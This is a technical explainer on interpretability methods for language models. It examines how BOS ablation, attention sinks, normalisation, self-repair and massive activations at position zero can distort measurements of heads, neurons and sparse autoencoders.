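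In several cases, the induction heads' direct contribution pushed the neuron down, and more strongly on repeated text, even though ablating the heads made the neuron fire less. Suppose a head contributes −1 to the neuron's input directly and +6 through later layers. Ablating the head lowers the input by 5, whereas direct attribution would imply a rise of 1. BOS ablation gets the sign of the total effect right because it reruns all later layers.

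L11H8 and the MLPs are only candidates for the middle of this route, because the attribution shows where the neuron's input changes but not whether these components received the signal from L5H1. Stolfo and colleagues present the whole circuit as preliminary.

### How far did the baseline heads move?

As with head 1.4 in the docstring model, a small effect from BOS ablation is uninformative if the head was already attending to BOS.

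The baseline heads could easily be in this state. Stolfo and colleagues found that the heads' average attention to BOS was above 60% on 1,000 ordinary web texts. They don't report this figure for the repeated texts they used in the ablations, nor do they report how much attention each ablation moved or how much the head's output changed.

An induction head's prefix-matching score sets a minimum on how much of its attention BOS ablation moves. If L5H1 gives 0.8 of its attention to the matching token on the second copy, forcing it to attend to BOS moves at least that much. For a baseline head, the minimum is below 0.1. The rule that keeps induction heads out of the baseline therefore also lets in heads whose attention the ablation barely changes.

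This could produce much of the contrast. If L5H1 attended to BOS with a weight of 0.1 on the second copy, and a baseline head did so with a weight of 0.85, BOS ablation would move 0.9 of L5H1's attention but only 0.15 of the baseline head's. If both heads influenced the neuron equally per unit of attention, and L5H1 accounted for a drop of 5, the baseline head would account for a drop of about 0.8, which would look like little effect on a plot. These weights are invented, but nothing in the paper rules them out.

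Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the baselines. L5H5 and L6H9 have the highest prefix-matching scores after L5H1, so ablation must have moved much of their attention too, yet ablating either one alone had little effect. A large change in a head's attention is therefore not enough to silence the neuron. The combined ablation brought 11.2378 close to its level on non-repeated text, whereas a general disturbance could have left it at any level. L5H1's opposite effects on 11.2870 at different positions are also hard to explain as damage from an unnatural input.

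Mean attention output ablation also partly avoids the objection. The token-specific part $t_i$ may be small, so the replacement may have changed the head's output only slightly. Even then, the result would mean that the constant part is enough to keep the neuron near its usual activation.

There is therefore good evidence that L5H1 causes a large part of the neuron's response. It is less certain whether this effect is specific to induction heads, because the baselines can't rule out that a non-induction head just as active on repeated text could affect the neuron too.

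### Beyond exact repetition

Language models also copy when they answer a question from a document in the prompt, though the wording seldom repeats exactly. In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) looked for the same interaction in this setting, using models with 4 to 13 billion parameters. They used mean ablation instead of BOS ablation and tested the models on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages.

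Ablating the five heads with the highest induction scores, on the answers where these heads were most active, typically lowered the overall activation of the entropy neurons in all three models tested. Ablating five random heads typically left it almost unchanged. In a separate test, ablating 30 entropy neurons lowered the entropy of the answers, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer had almost no effect.

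Ablating the induction heads raised the entropy of correct answers, even though these heads activate entropy neurons, which raise entropy. The heads also make the copied word more probable, which lowers entropy, and losing this effect outweighed losing the other. The entropy neurons partly offset the confidence that copying creates.

The comparison has much the same weakness as Stolfo's. Kuleshova and colleagues chose answers on which the induction heads were active, but didn't require the random heads to be active on them. Many of the random heads may already have been near their average output, in which case mean ablation would change little.

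They also report correlational evidence that most of the entropy neurons fired more strongly when the induction heads were less idle. They measured idleness with SinkRate, which is, for each head, the largest average share of attention that the answer's tokens gave to any single position. They took a high value to mean that the head was idle. SinkRate counts sinks anywhere in the text because these models often attend strongly to line breaks and punctuation as well as to the first token.

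SinkRate can help detect fabricated answers. A system that flags high-entropy answers as possible fabrications will wrongly flag some that the model has copied faithfully, because entropy neurons fire during copying. Kuleshova and colleagues multiply an answer's entropy by the SinkRate of the model's induction heads, which lowers the score when those heads are active. For Llama 2 7B on a set of search questions, the chance that a fabricated answer gets a higher score than a faithful one rose from 65% with entropy alone to 72%. SinkRate alone reached 70%, so most of the gain comes from detecting whether the model copied. The correction made results worse on yes-or-no answers, where there is little to copy. For Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the share of correct answers wrongly flagged from 31% to 43%.

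Most of the models in that study had extra training to follow instructions, while Stolfo and colleagues worked with base models. This difference probably matters little for the neurons themselves. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) used weights to identify ten entropy neurons per model and found a large overlap between base models and their post-trained versions. So, as the paper notes, entropy neurons can't explain why post-trained models differ from base models in confidence.

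If entropy neurons restrain copying, removing them should make a model copy more. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues tested this in *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) with prompts that contradict what the model knows, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They set 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, to their average activation. Where the model had given neither the prompt's answer nor its learned answer before this change, it switched to copying the prompt in 2.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% for random sets of neurons. Where it had given its learned answer, it switched in only 0.4% of cases, compared with 0.2% for random sets.

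These effects go in the expected direction but are small. That is also expected, because multiplying all token scores by the same factor never changes which token ranks highest, and the models always chose the highest-ranked token. The switches probably come from the neurons' effects outside the LayerNorm mechanism. Tighidet and colleagues also found that entropy neurons in Llama 3 8B have smaller weights than other neurons, so looking for large weights, which is how these neurons were discovered in GPT-2, is not a reliable way to find them in other models.

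### Neurons that change how much a head attends to BOS

Entropy neurons write to a part of the residual stream that attention sinks also use. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) reports that an early MLP in Llama 2 13B writes a very long vector at the BOS position, almost entirely in directions that the unembedding ignores. Such a vector suits heads that attend to BOS when inactive, because they should disturb the next-token prediction as little as possible.

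Other neurons change how much a head attends to BOS, the attention sink. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* calls neurons that increase this attention "attention deactivation neurons", because a head that attends to BOS writes very little. This effect runs in the opposite direction from the one in the induction head experiments, where a head changed a neuron.

A neuron with activation $n$ adds $n\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream. A head in a later layer multiplies the residual stream by its query matrix $W_Q$, so the neuron changes the head's query by $n\,W_Q w_{\text{out}}$, if we hold the normalisation fixed. The attention score of BOS is the product of this query and the key of BOS. Gurnee and colleagues therefore rank neurons by

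$$s = (W_Q\,w_{\text{out}}) \cdot k_{\text{BOS}}$$

with $w_{\text{out}}$ scaled to length 1. A positive $s$ suggests that the head will attend more to BOS when the neuron fires, and a negative $s$ that it will attend less. The calculation needs no text to run on, because the key of BOS is the same in every text. They computed it for every pair of neuron and head in a GPT-2 Medium model and compared the results with those for random directions.

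Because of the softmax, such a neuron can greatly change a head's output with a modest change to the score of BOS. In the earlier softmax example, a matching token with a score of 10 got 88% of the attention and BOS, with a score of 8, got 12%. If a neuron raises the score of BOS to 12, BOS gets 88% and the match 12%, so the head writes about a seventh of what it would have written about the match. The neuron changes how much the head writes, but the other tokens keep their attention relative to one another.

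The score is only a rough guide because the neuron changes the query, which the head compares with every key. If the neuron raised every token's attention score as much as that of BOS, the attention weights would stay the same. Its effect on attention to BOS depends on the difference $(W_Q w_{\text{out}}) \cdot (k_{\text{BOS}} - k_j)$ for the tokens $j$ that the head might otherwise attend to, and this difference varies with the text.

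Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on head 0 of layer 5 and neuron 4.3594, which had the highest score for that head of any neuron in layer 4. They used path ablation, which removes the neuron's contribution from that head's input at the current token but leaves it in place for every other component. They ablated at random positions in the second half of each text because attention to BOS can behave unusually when there are few other tokens to attend to.

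Where the neuron had been active, deleting its contribution reduced the head's attention to BOS and increased the norm of the head's output. The score predicts both changes, and the second follows largely from the first.

The paper plots five more neuron-head pairs from deeper in the model, in which some neurons activate heads and others deactivate them. Three of the neurons are in layer 14 and act on the same head in layer 15, so several neurons can control one head. In another pair, the neuron is in layer 20 and the head is in layer 22, so the two needn't be in neighbouring layers.

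The experiment shows that these neurons can turn particular heads up or down. It doesn't show how common such neurons are, because Gurnee and colleagues examined neuron-head pairs they had picked for their scores. They also measured only the length of the head's output, so it is still unclear whether the model's predictions depend on this control.

BOS ablation would not have found neuron 4.3594. Forcing the head in layer 5 to attend to BOS changes only what comes after that head, and the neuron comes before it, so the neuron's activation would not change. The ablation would also stop the neuron from affecting the head, because the head's attention would no longer depend on its query.

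## When does attention to BOS carry information?

Neurons like 4.3594 raise or lower a head's attention to BOS, so that attention varies with the text, and later layers can respond to the variation. BOS ablation fixes the head's attention to BOS at its maximum, which nearly switches most heads off. But some heads pass on information through how much they attend to BOS, and others have a large BOS value vector, so they write a substantial output whenever they attend to it. BOS-ablating either kind of head adds a signal to the residual stream.

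### Heads that signal by how much they attend to BOS

Let $b$ be the share of attention that a head at position $i$ gives to BOS, and let $\bar{v}_i$ be the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors. The head writes

$$h_i = W_O\left(b\,v_{\text{BOS}} + (1-b)\,\bar{v}_i\right)$$

Although $v_{\text{BOS}}$ is the same in every text, the share $b$ can vary between positions and so carry information.

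The small model in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* has two heads that work this way. One is head 1.2, in the second layer. At an argument name in the docstring, it divides its attention among that name, the same name in the function definition, and BOS. A name in the definition has no earlier occurrence, so the head divides its attention there between the name and BOS. If all these tokens had equal attention scores, BOS would get a third of the attention in the docstring and half in the definition.

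Heimersheim and Janiak shifted the head's attention among the three tokens and found that only the amount on BOS affected the model's performance. The two occurrences of a name probably have similar value vectors, so it makes little difference which one the head attends to.

How much head 1.2 attends to BOS affects heads 3.0 and 3.6, which pick out the answer in the last layer. In the earlier example, the answer is "files" and the docstring has just described "size". Both heads attend mostly to names in the definition, but also a little to the wrong answer "size" in the docstring. Varying head 1.2's attention to BOS changed how much head 3.0 attended to "size". Heimersheim and Janiak conclude that head 1.2 steers the last-layer heads away from docstring names and towards names in the definition.

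They also resampled the head's output at different positions and measured how far the correct name's score exceeded the best wrong name's. This lead averages about 0.5.

| Where head 1.2's output was resampled | Change in the correct name's lead |
|---|---|
| Names in the docstring | −0.12 |
| Earlier, incorrect names in the definition | +0.05 |
| The correct name in the definition | −0.20 |

The signs fit their explanation. If the head draws attention to names in the definition, this helps at the correct name and hurts slightly at the others.

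Suppose a researcher forces head 1.2 to attend only to BOS at "size" in the docstring. The share of its attention on BOS rises to 1, well above the half that would be typical of a name in the definition. The last-layer heads receive an exaggerated version of the signal that marks a definition name, so they should attend more to the wrong answer. The model's performance would drop because the ablation had falsely marked "size" as a definition name, but the researcher might conclude that head 1.2 had been passing on which word was there.

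Head 0.4, in the first layer, gives nearly the same score to every token. With equal scores, the softmax reduces to

$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{i+1}$$

so BOS gets 10% of the attention at position 9 and 1% at position 99. The share of attention on any one token thus indicates how far into the text the head is. Head 1.4 uses this when it acts as an induction head and has to choose between two docstring names that both follow "param". It prefers the more recent one. Swapping the positional embeddings of the two names hardly changed this preference, while swapping head 0.4's attention patterns at the two names proved decisive.

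Forcing head 0.4 to attend to BOS would make it write at every position what it normally writes only at position zero, rather than remove its output. Head 1.4 could then no longer distinguish the two names, and it would also receive a value far outside the range it normally gets at that point in a text.

A head's average attention to BOS helps to detect the second case but not the first. If its attention scores are equal, head 0.4 gives BOS an average of only about 7% of its attention over 64 tokens, so a researcher would see that BOS is not its resting place. Head 1.2, with the shares of a third and a half assumed above, would exceed the usual attention-sink threshold of 0.3.

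Larger models also have important heads that attend heavily to BOS. In Gemma 2 9B, *Function Induction and Task Generalization* identified four heads in the last two layers that attend mainly to the current token and BOS, yet directly affect the answer to a modified addition problem. In such a head, $b$ sets how strongly the head writes about the current token. BOS ablation therefore removes a signal, even though the head looks partly inactive from its attention pattern.

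### When the BOS value vector is large

In the earlier numerical example, a head gave a weight of 0.1 to BOS and weights of 0.1 and 0.8 to two words, and BOS had the small value vector (0.2, 0). Changing that vector to (1.5, 0) raises the neuron's normal input from 1.72 to 1.85. BOS ablation then lowers the input by only 0.35, to 1.5, even though the words supply 1.7 of the 1.85.

In general, let $r_{\text{BOS}}$ be what the neuron would receive if the head attended only to BOS, and $\bar{r}$ what it would receive if the head attended only to the words, in their usual proportions. BOS ablation changes the neuron's input by

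$$(1-b)\,(r_{\text{BOS}} - \bar{r})$$

In the example, $\bar{r}$ is $1.7/0.9$, or about 1.89. The result depends on how BOS compares with this number.

| Neuron's reading of BOS | Normal input | Input after BOS ablation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.72 | 0.20 | −1.52 |
| 1.5 | 1.85 | 1.50 | −0.35 |
| 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 0 |
| 3.0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | +1.00 |

The words contribute 1.7 in every row, but the ablation can make this contribution look strong, weak or absent. In the last row, the head appears to inhibit the neuron. Ablation can also show an effect when the words contribute nothing. If the neuron read nothing from the words and 1.5 from BOS, its normal input from the head would be 0.15, and ablation would raise it to 1.5.

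Whether the figure of −0.35 misleads depends on how often the head attends mainly to BOS elsewhere. If it often does, the neuron often receives about 1.5 from it, and 0.35 is a fair measure of how much the head's activity adds. If it never does, the researcher has introduced the 1.5 signal.

BOS value vectors are usually small, as *SinkRouter* (2026) also found. The first layer is a likely place for exceptions, because the massive activation that lets later heads keep the BOS value small has often not formed yet. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) measured BOS value vectors in a model that controls robots from images and instructions. The BOS vector had a length of 10.64 in the first layer, about half the image-token median of 20.43, and 0.73 in the second, where the median was 12.50. BOS met the criterion for a massive activation only from the second layer onward. This model isn't an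 ordinary language model, but the pattern is a reason to be careful with first-layer heads such as 0.4.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two uses of a sink that look the same on an attention map. One is the familiar no-op. The other is a broadcast, in which the sink has a value vector of ordinary size and the head adds roughly the same vector at many positions.

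A strongly concentrated head can only perform a no-op if the sink's value vector is short. Suppose a head gives at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention to the sink, its output is no longer than $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V$. Fesser and colleagues proved that the sink's value vector then satisfies

$$\|v_{\text{sink}}\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}$$

with values and outputs measured in the same space. For 95% attention, a largest value vector of length 10 and an output of at most 0.5, the sink's value vector can be no longer than about 1.05.

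DINOv2, a model that processes images, has two kinds of attention sink. One kind has value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual, while the other has vectors of normal length. Zeroing the short vectors hardly changed the final representations, but zeroing the normal-length ones changed them substantially. Replacing a normal-length vector with the same head's sink vector from another image changed the representations much less than zeroing it, which suggests that the head mostly adds the same vector regardless of the image.

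Image models have no causal mask, so an attention sink in one could in principle collect information about the whole image. In a language model, BOS can't attend to later tokens, so a head could only broadcast a constant from it. BOS-ablating such a head would then add this constant at full strength to positions that normally receive less of it.

The information that attention heads copy from the first token may matter little to a language model's overall performance. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) set the first token's value vector to zero in every head of two models, and performance dropped negligibly. Doing this only in heads that gave the first token more than 75% of their attention produced comparable or slightly better results. But an individual neuron could still depend on one head's BOS output without a noticeable effect on benchmark scores.

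### Are heads that rest on BOS dispensable?

If attending to BOS means doing nothing, deleting the heads that do it most should have little effect. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested this with Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*. They measured each head's average attention to the first token on MMLU questions, then zeroed the output weights of the heads with the highest averages. They exempted the first and last layers and did not retrain the models. Qwen3 has no BOS token, so for that model they measured attention to whichever token came first.

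When they removed heads one at a time, removing a head with high BOS attention had almost no effect on MMLU accuracy, while removing some of the heads with low BOS attention affected it. The table gives results before and after removing many heads at once. The column for GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, uses a pruning ratio of 12.5% for every model.

| Model and pruning ratio | Average on eight multiple-choice tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | GSM8K |
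|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, 12.5% | 64.8% / 64.1% | 10.2 / 11.3 | 39.2% / 26.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B, 25% | 71.6% / 69.4% | 10.2 / 13.6 | 71.5% / 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 25% | 67.3% / 63.1% | 7.7 / 20.6 | 49.1% / 44.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, 12.5% | 64.9% / 64.3% | 17.3 / 19.9 | 86.1% / 31.7% |

The multiple-choice averages support the claim that these heads are redundant, and the method preserved those averages better than pruning by weight or activation size did. The other results support the claim less well. Qwen3 lost almost two-thirds of its GSM8K score, and Llama's perplexity more than doubled. In January 2026, Sok and colleagues wrote that performance stayed close to the original even under aggressive pruning, but in their revised version they limited this claim to low and moderate pruning.

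One explanation for the GSM8K results is that many of the deleted heads attend mostly to BOS during multiple-choice questions but are active during step-by-step arithmetic. Ran-Milo's theorem describes such a head, which must attend to BOS everywhere except at its trigger to perform its task. High average attention to BOS could therefore indicate a specialised head as well as a useless one. Another explanation is that pruning causes small errors everywhere that build up over a long answer. Measuring the deleted heads' attention during GSM8K answers would help distinguish these explanations.

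In *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (March 2026), Schallon objects to calling these heads redundant. Between 31% and 44% of the heads in four BLOOM models gave more than half their attention to the first token. Schallon calls these heads dormant and accepts that removing them does little harm, but argues that they are capacity the model could have used.

To test this, Schallon gave such heads in a 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM model new random query, key and value weights, set their output weights to zero and trained only these heads. After two rounds, Schallon classed 379 of the 384 heads as healthy, up from 242. Training the heads without first randomising their weights restored none of them.

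The effect on predictions was mixed. After training on ordinary web text, the model's perplexity improved from 32.42 to 29.30 on new web text but worsened from 21.45 to 29.59 on a dozen varied test prompts. Any extra training on web text might have produced the same improvement, and the study did not give other heads equal training for comparison. The experiment shows that training can give these heads new attention patterns. It provides little evidence about whether the original heads were useful, because it erased most of their weights before training.

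Sok and Schallon therefore disagree more about the meaning of "redundant" than about the facts. Removing a head from a finished model can do little harm even if that head takes up capacity that a better-trained model would use. A BOS ablation depends on whether a particular head is active at a particular position, which neither result shows.

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, looked for a better criterion than attention to the first token. They compared 12 scores based on attention weights, value vectors or head outputs in 14 models. For each input, they zeroed the heads that a score marked as inactive, so a head could be inactive on one question and active on the next. The score that worked best in most models was the head's average output length relative to the other heads in its layer:

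$$s_h = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_i \|o_i^{(h)}\|}{\operatorname{mean}_{h'}\,\operatorname{mean}_i \|o_i^{(h')}\|}$$

where $o_i^{(h)}$ is the output of head $h$ at position $i$ before multiplication by $W_O$. The next table shows how many heads they could zero while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original.

| Model | Heads chosen by attention to the first token | Heads chosen by the best other score |
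|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.56% | 17.11% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.34% | 8.05% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.42% | 8.34% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.25% | 7.54% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.04% | 9.88% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.61% | 12.18% |

The last column has an advantage because it shows the best of 11 scores for each model on the same benchmark. Still, a single score, relative output length, ranked first in 8 of the 14 models and in the top three in 13.

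The two criteria can disagree, as in the numerical head. At its idle position, the head gives BOS 96% of its attention, so it counts as inactive by attention whatever the BOS vector is. An output criterion would distinguish between BOS vectors, because the head's output has a length of about 0.22 with a BOS vector of (0.2, 0) and about 1.46 with (1.5, 0). The second length is close to the 1.62 the head writes when active.

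*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) also found that attention is a poor predictor of how removing a head affects models that process sound and video as well as text. Removing some heads with high sink scores improved performance, while removing others with similar scores made it worse.

### How normalisation can hide or imitate an effect

Even if BOS ablation switches a head off cleanly, it also changes the divisor in later normalisation steps. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out what this does to the score of the correct next token. If $S$ is the final divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it, the score changes by

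$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

where $\Delta D$ is the change in the head's own direct contribution. The formula assumes that no later component responds to the ablation.

Suppose the token has a score of 15 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. If removing the head makes the divisor 2% smaller, so that $S/S'$ is about 1.02, the first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51. The score falls by only 0.21, less than half of the head's contribution. With a ratio of 1.04, the score rises by 0.08, so the head appears to lower the score when it actually raises it.

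Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for head L11H2 in Pythia-160M over a million tokens of training data. They looked at the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the correct prediction. The ratio exceeded 1 on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. They estimate that, across several models, the changed divisor typically makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution, though they treat this as a rough guide.

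They did not test BOS ablation. It should barely change the normalization divisor where a head already attends mostly to BOS, but it may shrink the divisor where the head was writing a large vector that pointed in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream. If the head's BOS output is large, the ablation may enlarge the divisor.

The same rescaling affects neurons. If a neuron's input weights are at right angles to everything the head writes, the head contributes nothing to it directly. But if the ablation shrinks the divisor before that neuron's layer by 2%, an input of 4 from other components becomes about 4.08, and the researcher records the change as an effect of the head.

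### How later components compensate

Later heads and neurons can also take over part of the ablated head's work, which researchers call self-repair. In the standard example, GPT-2 Small should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three "name mover" heads do most of the copying, and when researchers disable them, several backup heads copy the name instead.

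*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well ordinary ablation detects eight of these backups. It ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers by how much damage each caused when ablated alone. A backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 60% of the time, little better than guessing. Ranking the heads by how much their importance grew after the name movers were removed raised this to 94%.

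Compensation can hide an effect of BOS ablation if a backup head supplies a neuron with the signal that the ablated head normally provides. It can also create an effect if the backup head writes something extra that excites another neuron. That neuron then fires when the first head is ablated, and the researcher may conclude that the first head normally inhibits it.

It is tempting to imagine the backup head noticing a loss and stepping in. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a simpler explanation. They studied how four models judge whether a statement is true, a task in which one or two neurons per model carry about half of the effect. Instead of deleting that signal, they varied its strength, from $\lambda = 1$ for its normal value to $\lambda = -1$ for its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. Within this range, a later component's contribution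 $E$ to the verdict was close to a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = E_0 + \gamma\lambda$$

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope always opposes the main signal. When an ablation weakens the signal, the component's opposition weakens too, which looks like repair. The same rule held for seven of the ten testable heads in GPT-2 Small's name-copying task, and all seven had negative slopes.

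Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in their true-or-false task. This doesn't necessarily contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because removing a head's output often shortens the residual stream, while switching a signal to its opposite doesn't have to.

Their scale also measures how strong an ablation is. For the numerical head, let $\lambda = 1$ be its output at the active position and $\lambda = -1$ its output at the idle one, measured by their contribution to the neuron's input. With the small BOS vector, BOS ablation gives −1.07 and zero ablation gives −1.34. With the large BOS vector, BOS ablation gives exactly −1, but zero ablation gives about −9.6. Ahmad and colleagues found that the relationship stops being linear beyond −1, so the model's compensation at −9.6 would be hard to predict. Although zero ablation removes the head's entire output, it is therefore not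 a safe substitute for BOS ablation when the BOS vector is large.

Compensation may be a smaller concern for induction heads. Rushing and Nanda noticed, without measuring it systematically, that these heads do not seem to undergo self-repair. If this is true of GPT-2 Small, compensation is less likely to have distorted L5H1's large measured effect on neuron 11.2378.

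## How does the first position distort measurements of neurons?

Position zero can mislead researchers even when they ablate nothing. Studies of a neuron often start by recording how strongly it fires across many texts, on average and on particular words, and one unusual position per text is enough to distort these measurements.

### When a word sits at position zero

Without BOS, the first word of a text usually becomes the attention sink and takes on the sink's nearly constant internal state. A neuron that fires there may be responding to the position rather than the word.

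*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) identifies such a neuron, neuron 912, in the first layer of Llama 2 7B. The neuron multiplies two readings of its input, one of which perfectly separates first tokens from later ones. If a researcher ran the model without BOS and listed the words on which a neuron like this fires, the list might contain "The", "In" and "When". The researcher could easily, but wrongly, conclude that the neuron responds to capitalised function words.

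A word at position zero can also be hard for the rest of the model to use. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* gives an example from a small two-layer model without MLPs. The model has an induction circuit, so after token A has been followed by token B, the next A should make B more likely. When the text started with BOS, A, B, the model gave B an average probability of 0.055. When A was at position zero, the probability was 0.0000072, about 7,600 times lower.

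The post suggests that this happens because the model was trained with BOS. But removing BOS also moves A to position zero, and either change could be the cause. Testing a text that starts with an unrelated word, followed by A and B, would separate the two. Whatever the cause, a researcher who tested only the text without BOS could conclude that the model has no induction heads.

### Measuring a token on its own

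Researchers sometimes want a model's typical activation for a token, apart from any context. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, needed one for every token in the vocabulary to train their sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and hope each has a clear meaning. Dooms and Wilhelm estimated that 35–45% of the features in a published SAE for GPT-2 Small mainly represented common single tokens. They therefore gave their SAEs a lookup table with one vector per token, which left the dictionary free to represent context.

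The starting vector for a token *t*, called its unigram, is the activation at the second position when the model runs on BOS followed by *t*. A follow-up in September 2024 tested whether BOS was necessary. It took 50 texts of 1,024 tokens and compared the model's activation at each position with the unigram of the token there, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

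| Text used to estimate the activation of *t* | Similarity to the activations of *t* in real texts |
|---|---|
| *t* alone | Lowest in every model |
| BOS, then *t* | Much higher than for *t* alone; in Gemma, BOS works best |
| A random token, then *t* | Much higher than for *t* alone; in GPT-2, about as good as with BOS |
| BOS, then a fixed unrelated token | Higher than for *t* alone, although *t* is absent |

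The unrelated token was "Plugin" in GPT-2 and "Greater" in Gemma. On average, then, "Plugin" after BOS gives a better estimate of a GPT-2 token's activation than the token itself does at position zero. The control doesn't contain *t*, so its advantage can't come from the meaning of *t*, and moving away from position zero is enough to improve the estimate.

Replacing BOS with a random token did not make the estimate worse, which rules out the explanation that BOS supplies something special, at least in GPT-2. Any token apparently works, as long as it keeps *t* out of position zero. This agrees with Ran-Milo and colleagues' finding that the first token's embedding hardly affects the sink in GPT-2.

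A low cosine similarity doesn't prove that the model has erased the word. Suppose every one of the 768 entries of an ordinary GPT-2 vector is 2, and the vector at position zero is identical except for one entry of 3,000. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{3000 \times 2 + 767 \times 4}{\sqrt{3000^2 + 767 \times 4}\;\sqrt{768 \times 4}} \approx 0.05$$

even though 767 of the 768 entries match exactly. The word's information might still be there, hidden by one huge entry. Later layers would have trouble using it, however, because normalisation shrinks the other entries almost to nothing.

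The follow-up attributes the poor result for *t* alone to massive activations at position zero. This explanation fits GPT-2 better than Gemma, because Gemma 7B and the Gemma 2 models lose their massive activations without BOS. A lone token may give a poor estimate in these Gemma models because they work badly without BOS. That would also explain why a random first token is a weaker substitute in them.

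The follow-up also trained SAEs with lookup tables on GPT-2, computing the unigrams in six ways. Every two-token method gave a lower reconstruction error than *t* alone.

The same problem arises whenever we feed a model single words, each on its own, to find which ones activate a neuron most. In a model that overwrites position zero, nearly every word produces the same vector there, so the neuron would seem to respond to all words or to none.

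### How one value spoils an average

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3,000 at position zero and 1 at each of the other 127 positions of a text. Its average is

$$\frac{3000 + 127 \times 1}{128} \approx 24.4$$

which is not close to the activation at any position.

Mean ablation with this value causes problems at every position. At an ordinary position, it raises the activation from 1 to 24.4, so it activates a neuron the researcher meant to silence. At position zero, it removes more than 99% of the activation. If the neuron helps create the sink, this edits the BOS state, and any damage to the predictions may come from losing the sink.

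The average also depends on the length of the text. With 1,024 positions and the same activations, it would be 3.9, so two researchers using texts of different lengths could ablate the same neuron with very different values.

The first position can cause a search for outliers to miss large activations elsewhere or to count the same event many times. The standard deviation of the 128 activations is about 264, so a threshold of three standard deviations above the mean is about 816. That threshold would miss an activation of 300 on a later word, even though 300 is 300 times the usual level. A fixed threshold of 100 would catch that activation, but across a thousand texts would also count a thousand outliers at position zero, which all represent the same event.

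The first position most distorts top-activating examples, the texts on which a neuron fires most strongly. Suppose this neuron also rises to 8 whenever the text contains "Mr.". In a list of its 20 strongest activations over a thousand texts, all 20 would come from position zero and none from "Mr."

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* avoids part of this problem by computing separate averages for position zero and for later positions. It defines a massive activation as a value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. One extreme value barely changes a median, which in the example is 1 with or without position zero.

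The effect of position zero also depends on the layer, because massive activations don't last through the whole model. Sun and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B they disappear in the second-to-last layer. An average of the residual stream may therefore look normal in the first or last layer but not in the middle of the model.

### What position zero does to sparse autoencoders

SAEs are especially exposed to this problem because they are trained to reproduce activations, and squared error gives large activations most of the weight. *Tokenized SAEs* also mentions that the BOS vector appears once in the SAE's training data for every text. If 300 million training tokens are split into texts of 256 tokens, the data contains more than a million copies of that vector.

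Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much massive activations dominate the data. For each model, they calculated the share of total variance in a middle layer's activations that lies along the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. They then repeated the calculation without position zero.

| Model | Share of variance, all positions | Share without position zero |
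|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with BOS | 97% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without BOS | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2, and in Llama with BOS, nearly all the dominance of this direction comes from position zero. In Qwen, and in Llama without BOS, excluding that position hardly reduces the dominance, probably because other tokens in these models also carry massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* found them on ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold" in some models, including Falcon 7B. Dropping position zero from a dataset is a reasonable default, but it may not remove every extreme value.

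A dominant direction makes an SAE look better than it is. Researchers usually report the share of variance that an SAE fails to explain. If the first principal component accounts for a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, then

$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside that direction}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

For GPT-2, $w_1 = 0.97$, so the factor is about 33. An SAE that leaves 0.4% of the total variance unexplained therefore leaves about 13% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

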